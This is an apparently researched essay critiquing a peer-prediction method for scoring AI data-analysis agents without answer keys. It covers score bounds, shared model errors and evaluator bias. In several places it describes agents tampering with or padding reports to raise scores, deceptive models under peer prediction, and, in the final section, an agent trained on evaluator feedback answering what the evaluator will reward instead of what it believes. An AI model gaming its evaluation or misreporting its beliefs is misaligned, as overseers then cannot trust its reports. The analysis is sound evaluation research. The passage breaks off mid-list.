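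A more promising target is the average W over all the lists a given evaluator would write for these traces. Robertson took a first step toward estimating this average by using three independent evaluators. Publishing their separate values would show how much W varies from list to list, which the correlations he reports do not.

### How much can anyone certify?

Robertson also has a mathematical reason for using total variation. Robertson and Koyejo prove a theorem about the largest lower bound on information that any method can safely certify. The method is given only a table of counts for $N$ pairs of reports, without row or column labels. Its bound must be below the true information with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution of the reports.

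The limit comes from rare reports, which hardly ever occur twice in a small sample. If none repeats, the table looks the same whether there are a few thousand possible combinations or a billion. A method that has to be right in both cases can't establish more information than the smaller number allows.

The theorem makes this exact. For any whole number $k$, with probability at least $1-\delta-1/k$, the certified figure is no higher than the information in $M = 2kN^2$ equally likely sources that the reports identify perfectly. In total variation, that information is $1 - 1/M$, because one shuffled pair in $M$ comes from the same source by accident. (With two equally likely sources this gives 0.5, the maximum for yes-or-no answers.) The ceiling is therefore

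$$1 - \frac{1}{2kN^2}.$$

For Shannon's mutual information it is $\ln(2kN^2)$.

| Pairs ($N$), with $k = 20$ | Ceiling for TVD-MI | Ceiling for Shannon information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99975 | 8.3 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.99999998 | 17.5 nats |

Shannon information has no upper limit, but the amount that can be certified does, and raising that ceiling by one nat (the unit for natural logarithms) takes about 1.65 times as many pairs. If the true value is very large, most of it cannot be certified. TVD-MI never exceeds 1, so the ceiling on its certified value hardly restricts anything. This is a fair reason to prefer TVD-MI when a certified figure is needed.

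But the theorem establishes only that no valid method can certify more than the ceiling, not that any method can certify that much. With ten pairs of long traces, all different, the unlabelled table is the same whatever the traces contain, so the only safe lower bound is zero, even though the ceiling is 0.99975.

Getting above zero requires a critic that reads the traces, and the theorem doesn't cover such critics. Robertson and Koyejo distinguish the theorem from a second result, that for a fixed critic the error in the measured score shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. The estimator reply relies on this second result, so it requires a fixed critic.

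### What a critic throws away

A valid lower bound can still be too low to use. In his September paper, Robertson works out what a critic loses when it treats different reports as the same. His example is a report $Y = (X, U)$ made of two independent fair coin tosses, where $X$ is the task and $U$ is irrelevant. For instance, $X could be which of two datasets the worker received, and $U$ could be whether the report opens with a table.

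The critic decides what has to match for two reports to count as the same. The score is the amount of information about the task that remains when matching reports are treated as identical. The scoring procedure runs the worker repeatedly, on the same task and on new ones, until it gets matching reports. Robertson discusses the first, second and fourth rows of the table below. The third row and the last column follow from his formulas.

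| What has to match | Task information kept, in nats | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ and $U$ | 0.69 (all of it) | 7 |
| $X$ only | 0.69 (all of it) | 4 |
| $U$ only | 0 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 |

Ignoring $U$ loses no information about the task and saves three runs. In general, if $A$ is the label that the critic gives to a report, the loss is $I(X;Y\mid A)$, the information about the task that remains in the report once the label is known. The loss is zero exactly when the critic gives the same label only to reports that would lead a reader to the same beliefs about the task.

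Fifteen queries merge traces in the same way, since all traces with the same 15 answers are scored as identical. In Robertson's September mechanism, an evaluator that asked only about $U$ would get a score of zero, so the bad choice would show in the score. W lacks this protection because the task never varies in the trial, so a query about an opening table can count as much as a query about the starting date.

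Adding queries doesn't always recover what is lost. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives the example of a judge whose rubric covers only the final answer to a problem. Each of ten possible answers has a valid solution and a flawed one, and no rubric limited to the final answer can tell the two apart, however long it is. Likewise, a hundred queries about the medians in the agents' reports would not distinguish an agent that computed 45.3 days correctly from one that got the figure through two errors that cancelled out.

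### Tampering with reports under a poor critic

The data processing inequality protects only the true value of TVD-MI, not the score of the critic someone uses. It therefore does not fully support Robertson's claim in the February post that "an agent cannot game the measurement by adding noise or stripping information."

For example, two agents might each report $X$ and $U$. They see the same $X$, but each has its own $U$, such as a habit of opening with a table. The critic labels a pair real only if both parts match. Real pairs match half the time and shuffled pairs a quarter of the time, so J is 0.25. The true TVD-MI is 0.5, which a better critic would reach by looking only at $X$.

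Now both agents leave out $U$, and one of them also reverses a random fifth of its reports of $X$. Real pairs match 80 percent of the time and shuffled pairs 50 percent.

| | Honest reports | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| True TVD-MI | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| J of the critic that requires a full match | 0.25 | 0.30 |

This critic's score rose even though the agents removed information and added noise. Robertson and Koyejo also saw scores rise under tampering in their experiments. The theorem compares the best critic for the honest reports with the best critic for the altered ones, but this critic happens to fit the altered reports much better than the honest ones.

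The lower bound still holds, since 0.30 is below the 0.50 that honest reports share. Agents can't raise a fixed critic's expected score above what the honest reports share by altering their finished reports, but if a poor critic scores the honest reports below that amount, they can raise the score towards it. With this critic, that is enough to rank the pair that tampered above an honest pair that shared more information.

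## What has been tested, and what has not?

Robertson's second reply is that only evidence can settle whether the method generalises. He is right to look for it, since no theorem shows how good a language model's questions will be. In *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, he cites an earlier study of mutual evaluation in ten domains and the correlations between his three evaluators. He also calls using an agent to measure agents "new territory" and concedes that the correlations come from one task on one dataset.

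The ten-domain study is much the stronger evidence of the two, but it tested a different method.

### Ten domains with known culprits

Robertson and Koyejo built their test agents so that they knew which ones were good. In each domain they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about 30 different instructions for the same job. They classed agents as good-faith if the instructions were to do the job faithfully, or in an unusual style such as poetry or bureaucratic prose. The problematic agents had instructions to change facts subtly, to hint at conspiracies that weren't in the article, or to write three bullet points of no more than five words each. Two domains were translation, seven were summarisation, and one was peer review of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

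The critic, also GPT-4o-mini, read two outputs at a time and graded the evidence that they came from the same source. For comparison, the same model judged which of two outputs was better, with or without access to the source text.

The study reports two measures of success. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, divided by a standard deviation, and 0.5 counts as a medium effect. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a pair of faithful agents scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic agent. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Six of the ten domains show the range of results:

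| Domain | Compression (input to output) | d, TVD-MI | d, judge with source | AUC, TVD-MI | AUC, judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (news translation) | 1.1 to 1 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.710 | 0.654 |
| Opus Books (literary translation) | 1.3 to 1 | 3.08 | 3.50 | 0.703 | 0.743 |
| PubMed (medical summaries) | 6.7 to 1 | 6.53 | 8.14 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| Reddit TIFU (summaries of stories) | 16.1 to 1 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.772 | 0.655 |
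| XSum (very short summaries) | 18.5 to 1 | 6.69 | 3.39 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| ICLR (peer review) | 20.2 to 1 | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.544 | 0.483 |

TVD-MI had a d above 0.5 in all ten domains, compared with nine for the judge with the source and four for the judge without it. The judge without the source preferred the problematic agents in three domains.

The judge that could read the source beat TVD-MI on Opus Books by both measures and on PubMed by Cohen's d. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated parts of those two experiments with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the judge's lead grew (4.74 against 1.85 on Opus Books, 9.68 against 6.71 on PubMed). This result may not be typical, because the Opus Books sample had only 30 items and the larger model was tested only in the two domains where the judge was already ahead. But the source is often available for a data analysis, as it was for the TMLR audit,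 and a judge that can read it is then a serious competitor to TVD-MI.

A d of 7 would normally mean that two groups hardly overlap, but an AUC of 0.77 means that the critic ranks nearly a quarter of the comparisons the wrong way round. The figures are compatible because d compares averages over many pairs of agents, and the errors of single comparisons largely cancel in those averages. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* shows how much averaging helps. It ranks 4 faithful and 15 problematic agents by their mean scores over 200 PubMed texts. With only a third of the possible scores, it gets an AUC of 0.967, equivalent to ranking the faithful agent first in 58 of the 60 possible comparisons. The February trial had only one task, so it could not average over tasks.

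### Why peer review was hard

Robertson and Koyejo attribute the poor result in peer review to extreme compression, since a review leaves out most of the paper. The XSum results cast doubt on this explanation, because XSum summaries are almost as compressed and TVD-MI did very well on them.

A more likely reason is that even a bad review, if it is long, reveals which paper it is about. The reviews could run to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 150 for the summaries. Faithful reviews had an average TVD-MI score of 0.901, compared with 0.894 for low-effort reviews and 0.893 for reviews that altered the paper's results. The critic correctly identified nearly all of them as coming from the same source, so the score barely separated good reviews from bad ones. A full trace of a data analysis also contains many clues to its task, so a same-source critic might have the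 same problem.

The scores also seem to favour outputs that resemble those of the other agents. ICLR's human reviews scored 0.818, below both the low-effort reviews and the ones with altered results. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, human summaries scored 0.636 and summaries with invented hints of conspiracy scored 0.623. Almost everything else in the comparison came from GPT-4o-mini, so the human texts were unlike the rest. The quality judge did far worse on the news articles, even with the source, giving the human summaries 0.234 and the conspiracy ones 0.703.

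### How far the preregistration helps

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses in advance. They list three departures from the plan: they expanded it from three domains to ten, merged four categories of agent into two, and added the AUC measure during the analysis. One prediction failed. They expected detection to get steadily worse as compression increased, but for TVD-MI it was best at around 11 to 1.

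The researchers merged the categories after exploring the data, which is the kind of freedom at issue in the circularity objection. This probably did little harm, because most of the effects are many times larger than the threshold of 0.5. The labels are more debatable, since even a study with known culprits depends on someone's decision about what makes an agent good. For example, a reviewer who glossed over a paper's limitations was labeled as acting in good faith, while a translator who used words a child could understand was labeled as making a low effort.

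### Attacks that raised the score

Robertson and Koyejo also tampered with the Reddit summaries in four ways, to see whether surface patterns would confuse the critic.

| Change to the summaries | Change in raw TVD-MI score | AUC, TVD-MI | AUC, judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Switching the case of letters at regular intervals | +0.070 | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| Changing the format and inserting tags | +0.077 | 0.745 | 0.667 |
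| Adding a string of X's | +0.029 | 0.759 | 0.649 |
| Inserting short codes at intervals | +0.113 | 0.714 | 0.536 |

TVD-MI still separated the agents better than the judge did. But the results don't support Robertson's claim that agents cannot game the measure or his claim that surface manipulation cannot flip rankings. The AUC fell by up to 0.065, and raw scores rose under all four changes, although the rise from padding was within the margin of error. In the paper, Robertson and Koyejo write more carefully that the upper limit on TVD "does not by itself prevent ranking manipulation."

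An imperfect critic's score can rise without contradicting the data processing inequality, as in the earlier example. The theorem also may not apply to the tags and codes, which Robertson and Koyejo derived from the context. If "the context" means the original story, two summaries of the same story would have gained a matching label that neither had before.

The post also contrasts an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 for mutual evaluation under attack with an AUC near 0.50 for judges. The 0.50 figure fits the judge without the source, which scored between 0.456 and 0.505. But this judge barely distinguished good agents from bad on the Reddit summaries even before any attack (d = 0.05, not significantly different from zero). The judge with the source barely changed under two of the attacks and got clearly worse under the other two.

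None of the attacks came from an agent trying to raise its own score. Robertson and Koyejo make an explicit exception for agents that add shared but useless detail, such as by copying as many names and figures from the source as possible. This would increase the overlap with other agents' reports but make the report worse to read. They did not test this strategy, and they suggest that preventing it will probably take task-specific rules, better critics or a separate quality check.

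On W, the same tactic could backfire. Suppose the 15 queries all ask whether a trace contains something useful. An agent that reports everything always gets 15 yeses, so its answers don't vary, and its TVD-MI with every other agent is zero. The most thorough agent would get the lowest possible score. An attack that succeeds against the same-source critic may fail against W, and good results for the critic don't guarantee that W is hard to game.

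### A fixed question is not a written one

Robertson argues that the TMLR audit is "somewhere in the middle" of the earlier study's domains, which ranged from translation to peer review. If he means the compression ratio, this is doubtful, because the audit reduced the dates of 4,865 papers to a short list of statistics, a ratio that is probably well above 20 to 1.

The bigger difference is that the critic applied a fixed question to pairs of outputs from 100 to 500 sources per domain, while the February evaluator had to write its own questions. The study shows that a small model can recognise shared content. An evaluator needs that ability to write useful queries, but it must also decide which shared content matters, which the study did not test.

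### Why agreement between evaluators is weak evidence

The correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 do concern evaluators that wrote their own queries. To see how little they reveal about accuracy, think of each evaluator's score for an agent as the sum of three parts: the agent's true reliability, an error that all the evaluators share, and an error peculiar to one evaluator. If these parts are independent and have variances $V_T$, $V_S$ and $V_O$, then

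$$r_{\text{between evaluators}} = \frac{V_T+V_S}{V_T+V_S+V_O}, \qquad r_{\text{with the truth}} = \sqrt{\frac{V_T}{V_T+V_S+V_O}}.$$

If evaluators' scores correlate with each other at 0.81 and the evaluators share no error, each evaluator's scores correlate with the truth at 0.9. If true reliability makes up only 9 percent of the variance and shared error makes up 72 percent, the evaluators still correlate at 0.81, but their correlation with the truth is 0.3. If true reliability contributes nothing, their correlation with the truth is zero. Agreement between evaluators therefore sets an upper limit on their accuracy but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

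The evaluators in the trial could share errors. A trace that mentions many statistics will probably get many yeses on any evaluator's list of queries, which affects its score whether or not the analysis is sound. The correlation could also be high because every evaluator gave the five agents that counted from the first review very different scores from the other 31, even if the evaluators disagreed completely about the order of the 31. Evaluators from the same model family may also share other habits.

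*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* reports a somewhat better check, in which critics from two model families, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, ranked the agents similarly (rank correlation 0.872). This makes it less likely that the ranking came from one model's quirks. But a person wrote the question both critics answered, so the result doesn't show that two families would write equally good questions.

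### Small experts and large participants

The most extensive independent evidence on peer prediction with language models comes from *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. The questions had known answers, but the scoring method had no access to them.

Their method has three roles. A "source" and a "target" both answer a question, and an "expert", usually a smaller model, predicts the target's answer with and without the source's answer in view. The source earns

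$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

where $A_s$ is its own answer and $A_t$ is the target's. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the source earns log 4, or about 1.39. The idea is that honest and informative answers help the expert most.

In the main test of deception, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. A language model that judged the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, including gaps of more than 100 to 1. They argue that this is because a weak expert can't solve the question itself, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a misleading answer damages its prediction more.

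The correlation with correct answers is much less encouraging. This table shows how closely the scores tracked correctness for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
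| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but this can't explain why the correlation changes sign. With the largest expert, the correlation was negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

Subject matter made just as much difference. Within each subject area, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.75 for physics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. An audit of public dates is probably more like the mathematics questions, but a dispute over which control variables to include may not be.

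The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when there were two or more of them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

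These findings support Robertson's view that generalisation is an empirical matter, and they show why his own evidence is insufficient. The same method can do well in one setting and rank answers backwards in another, and the scores alone don't reveal the failure. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best. However, their experts only predict answers, and knowing less can help with that. An evaluator writing good questions about a data analysis presumably needs to understand the analysis.

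### Agents that write tests

Other researchers have built agents that design evaluations. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) describes one that reads another agent's code, interviews its developer, searches for known problems with similar systems and lists likely weaknesses. It then plays a user in conversations that probe each weakness, making them harder or easier depending on how well the tested agent does. The model that designs each test also grades the result.

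Researchers compared the testing agent with ten professional annotators on two AI agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia articles. A full run of the testing agent took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days. Both found problems with the planner's handling of constraints and the writer's citations. Five annotators complained about the travel planner's tone and three about the Wikipedia writer's, but the testing agent reported no problems with tone.

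Komoravolu and Mrini claim that the testing agent found more diverse and severe failures than the annotators, but their figures for the travel planner make this hard to accept. The agent examined five kinds of weakness that no annotator had reported, such as contradictory requests and nonsensical input. On four of the five, it gave the planner between 8.2 and 8.9 out of 10, which suggests that the planner handled them well. The claim is better supported for the Wikipedia writer, which scored 3.5 on contradictory constraints.

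When the testing agent ran without its code analysis and web search, the score it gave the Wikipedia writer's citations fell from 6.0 to 1.7, and the score it gave for consistency over a conversation rose from 4.3 to 8.5. The Wikipedia writer had not changed, so an evaluator's scores can depend heavily on what it reads before designing the test. This is a reason to let evaluators read widely, but the experiment can't show which scores were more accurate, because nobody knew how many faults the two tested agents had.

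Human tests are also an imperfect standard. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that uses language models to audit agent benchmarks, and reports that it found weaknesses in two prominent benchmarks that people had already reviewed. An agent that disagrees with human testers may therefore have noticed something they missed.

EvalAgent, from *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), may be the system most similar to Robertson's evaluator. It takes an agent's source code and traces, writes evaluation criteria, and produces code to apply them. The paper distinguishes this from judging, which requires criteria that already exist. Running code also removes any doubt about how the evaluator answers its own queries.

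Planting faults in agents would supply the missing ground truth. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this with AgentEval, a system that generates tests for customer-service agents and similar programs. Those agents have few real faults, so the researchers create "mutant" agents with deliberate ones and check whether the generated tests and the judge catch them. But AgentEval can start a new conversation to expose a fault, while Robertson's evaluator can only ask about existing traces.

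### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how well an evaluator's queries find known faults in traces it hasn't read. The experiment would be fairly cheap:

1. Choose 40 data-analysis tasks with answers that people have checked, and have ten agents do each one. At the trial's price per run, this costs around $160.
2. For each task, let several evaluators independently read the traces of five agents and write 15 queries. After that, nobody may change the queries.
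3. Make two altered copies of each of the other five traces. One copy has a fault, such as code that sorts reviews by the wrong date, and the other has a harmless change, such as a reordered table. Rerun the code in both cases so that the rest of the trace matches the change.
4. Answer the queries for the originals and the copies. A fault counts as caught if it changes at least one answer, and a harmless change that does the same counts as a false alarm.

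This gives 200 faults and 200 harmless changes. The share of faults caught minus the share of harmless changes wrongly flagged is Youden's J again, this time measured against changes known to be faulty or harmless. If an evaluator catches 70 percent of the faults, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, or more if faults in the same task tend to be caught together. Some of the traces the evaluators read should contain faults too, but a few types of fault should appear only in traces they haven't read, so that the experiment can show whether the queries find anything new.

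The evaluators should include people and models from different families. Their queries should also be compared with two simple baselines: a list of queries written from the task specification alone, and a direct comparison of the agents' headline figures. If the evaluators' queries don't reveal more faults than these baselines do, reading all those traces isn't worth the effort.

A second part of the experiment should vary how many agents have the same fault, because W may not fall as errors spread. Suppose 36 agents do the same task, every sound trace gets 14 yeses on 15 queries, and a fault turns five of those yeses into noes. The formula for TVD-MI then gives these values:

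| Agents with the fault, out of 36 | W |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.119 |
| 18 | 0.188 |
| 36 | 0.480 |

W hardly changes when five agents are wrong, but it is almost four times as high when all the agents are wrong as when none are. Another list of queries could produce the opposite pattern. Without known faults, an analyst who sees W rise from 0.12 to 0.19 can't tell whether the agents have become more reliable or half of them have started making the same mistake.

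The experiment would also test whether pairs of evaluators that agree closely catch more faults. If they do, Robertson's correlations would become more persuasive. But if evaluators agree just as closely while missing most of the faults, the correlations could not substitute for known answers.

Planted faults may be cruder than the mistakes agents make by themselves, so the sample should include some natural errors that experts have confirmed. The fault also has to be visible in what the evaluator receives. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) makes the general point that an evaluation depends on the judge's input as well as on the judge. If a trace leaves out the code that sorted the reviews, a missed sorting error is no evidence that the evaluator asked bad questions.

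## What if the evaluator shares the agents' mistakes?

An evaluator that catches most planted faults could still miss a mistake it would have made itself. Robertson partly acknowledges this in *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, writing that agents running "the same mistaken pipeline" stay informative about each other and that detecting such an error takes outside evidence. Yet he states that no agent that reached the analysis stage produced incorrect code. He doesn't explain how he established this, and the agents' agreement can't establish it. His own matching audit doesn't settle it either, because he took his dates from the same website, so anything easy to misread there could have misled him too.

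### One misread date

Suppose the website stores two dates for each review, the day the reviewer posted it and the day they last edited it, and all 36 agents mistake the second for the first. Some reviewers edit their reviews weeks later, so the agents start the clock too late. The true median might be 58 days, but every trace reports 45.3. Some queries would reveal this and others would not:

| Query | Answers | What a reader could learn |
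|---|---|---|
| Does the trace report a median of about 45 days? | 36 yes | Nothing about the mistake |
| Did the agent count from the third review? | 36 yes | Nothing about the mistake |
| Does the code use the date on which each review was posted? | 36 no | The mistake itself |
| Did the agent compare any dates with the journal's web pages? | 36 no | That nobody checked the dates |
| Does the output include any reviews dated after the decision? | Depends on the edits | That something is wrong with the dates |

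An evaluator with the same misreading would have no reason to write the third query. It wouldn't realise that the agents had two dates to choose from, so it would take "counted from the third review" as a complete description of the code. An evaluator that knew about both dates might also leave the query out, because Robertson describes the job as designing "discriminating queries" and this one doesn't discriminate between the traces.

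The last query can reveal the shared mistake because anyone can see that a review shouldn't come after the decision it led to. Agents and evaluators can discover a mistake they share if it produces a result that conflicts with something else they know. This misreading would produce no such conflict if reviewers always finished editing before the decision.

Even the third query wouldn't change W in a way that signals trouble, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. Someone has to read the answers and know that "no" is wrong.

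Shared mistakes can also raise the score. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question about many contracts. Half the right answers are yes, and each agent is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. TVD-MI then depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

| Correlation between errors | Contracts on which they match | TVD-MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.18 |
| 0.56 | 86% | 0.36 |
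| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

The agents are equally accurate in every row. The middle row uses a correlation that researchers measured between three leading models in 2026.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Good models agree on right answers anyway, so the comparison included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

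Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key contains an error, good models will agree on the correct answer, which the key marks wrong, so they will look worse than they are. But one wrong option is also often more tempting than the rest, and an evaluator might make the same mistake as the agents.

More recent models do not seem to have escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known preferences. On average the models were right 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between $k$ judges into an effective number of independent ones:

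$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times0.56}\approx1.4.$$

Averaging the three judges' error rates therefore removes only as much chance variation as averaging the rates of 1.4 independent judges would. The 1.4 figure doesn't predict how often the three judges' majority vote will be right.

Adding more judges helps less and less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. If the average correlation stays at 0.39, the formula never gives more than 2.6 independent votes, however many judges there are. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of the 319.

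An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall from independent voting when Kohli sorted the items into three levels, and 13.5 percent with ten levels.

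A different kind of automatic judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models grade against set criteria. The language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one decision model, even when warned against reading the criteria too literally. The paper lists several possible causes, including unwritten conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them.

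Shared errors also affect how models score each other, because a judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 models on thousands of difficult questions. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the correlation arose because better models also tended to resemble the judges. After controlling for accuracy, they found a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65.

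In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41. Excluding the judge from the evaluated models therefore doesn't remove its bias toward related models. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

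In all these studies, someone other than the evaluator supplied the questions. The studies show that an evaluator reading a trace might accept an error it would have made itself, but not whether similar models also overlook the same questions.

### Tests that favour their author

Studies of models that write tests come closer to this. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, then had all three translate every text. They compared each model's average rank on its own test with its rank on the tests by the other two. To separate writing a test from marking it, they ran one version in which an independent program scored the translations and another in which the author of the test did so. The table gives the averages for four languages with few speakers online, all translated into English:

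| Change in rank on the model's own test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| The model writes and marks the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

A negative figure means a better rank, so GPT-4.1 gained about a quarter of a place from writing the test. When the models also marked the answers, each one ranked itself first.

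The bias probably arose because the models wrote these languages poorly and relied on a few repetitive patterns. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias. When the models wrote in English and translated into two of the same languages, the bias from writing the test almost disappeared.

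This suggests the effect could be small for data analysis in English. Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, using the same model to write the questions and judge the answers. They describe the bias in English as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still gained 0.205 of a place. *Silencer* (2025), another study of models that write benchmarks, attributes the bias to several causes and concludes that no single remedy will be enough.

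A test-writer can favour itself by setting tasks it does well. The February evaluator set no tasks, but a similar evaluator could favour its own model by asking about what that model tends to report. If Claude agents usually mention the longest delay and GPT agents usually mention the spread, a Claude evaluator might ask only about the longest delay. Robertson's trial couldn't show a preference between model families because all the evaluated agents ran on Claude.

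Xu and colleagues' comparison would work here with little change. One evaluator from each of three families could write 15 queries about the same mixed group of traces, and researchers could compare how each family's agents score on their own evaluator's list and on the other two. This would detect favouritism, but not a mistake that all three families make, because such a mistake would affect all three lists in the same way.

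### Agreeing on the grammar

Agents can share accurate information and still leave out what matters, like the graders mentioned earlier who check grammar and ignore correctness. Schoenebeck and Yu call this the problem of cheap signals and credit it to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown.

To see why checking the grammar pays, suppose half the essays in a course are correct and half have good grammar, and the two are unrelated. A careful grader can tell whether an essay is correct 80 percent of the time. Any grader can tell whether the grammar is good 98 percent of the time, after a quick look. If two graders' errors are independent, their scores are:

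| What both graders report | Reports that match | TVD-MI | TVD-MI among essays with equally good grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 68% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Grammar | 96% | 0.46 | 0 |

The graders earn more than twice as much by checking the grammar, even though their reports then contain no information about correctness. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes to a finished report.

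The last column gives a partial solution, which Schoenebeck and Yu attribute to Kong and Schoenebeck. The mechanism separates essays with good grammar from those with poor grammar and measures the shared information within each group. Reports about grammar are then worth nothing, because two graders who agree that an essay has good grammar add no information when every essay in the group does. Reports about correctness keep their full value in this example. In a real course, good grammar probably correlates somewhat with correct work, so careful graders would lose some credit too.

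Robertson's agents had no payoff and so no reason to coordinate on features they could produce even with a wrong analysis, but the evaluator could still choose such features itself. Its five presentation queries are the obvious candidates, since an agent can include an extreme statistic whether its analysis is right or wrong. Some queries in the other groups may have the same problem; for example, an agent that misreads every date can still report a sample size.

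The effect on W could be large. Take the two agents from the earlier example that matched on 10 of 15 queries and scored 0.16. Suppose they match on all five presentation queries, with three yeses and two noes. On the other ten, they share three yeses and two noes and differ on five. The first agent then has five yeses on those ten queries and the second has six. If their answers were unrelated, we would expect both to say yes on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the ten, which is exactly the fraction on which they do. Their TVD-MI on statistics and method is therefore zero, and their whole score, which is above the trial's average, comes from adding the presentation queries.

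Robertson himself attributes part of the scores within each Claude model to variation in presentation. If he is right, presentation considerably influenced a score that readers may take as a measure of sound analysis.

### When training rewards the evaluator's mistakes

So far, the agents' mistakes have been unintentional. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that knows more than its evaluator and learns from the evaluator's feedback. Its latent knowledge is what it knows about facts that are hidden from whoever asks the questions. The researchers want a training method that makes such an agent answer honestly, which they define as giving the answer it considers most probable.

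In their model, the agent is asked for the value of $Y$ and gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, $E$, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, in some training situation, the agent's information $o$ makes one value most probable for the truth and another most probable for the evaluator's guess:

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid o)\;\ne\;\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid o).$$

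Suppose an agent in training knows that the website stores two dates. It is 90 percent sure that the true median is 58 days, but 95 percent sure that the evaluator uses the edit date and will mark 45 as correct. Answering 45 earns 0.95 on average, while answering 58 earns at most 0.05. An agent that always chooses the answer with the highest expected reward will answer 45, even though it believes the true median is probably 58.

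The theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is dishonest, because it simulates the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. Such an agent may still be honest whenever the evaluator is right. The theorem doesn't apply to random mistakes if the truth remains the most probable verdict.

The result rests on strong assumptions:

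- A robustly capable agent gives the answer with the highest expected reward in every situation the theorem covers.
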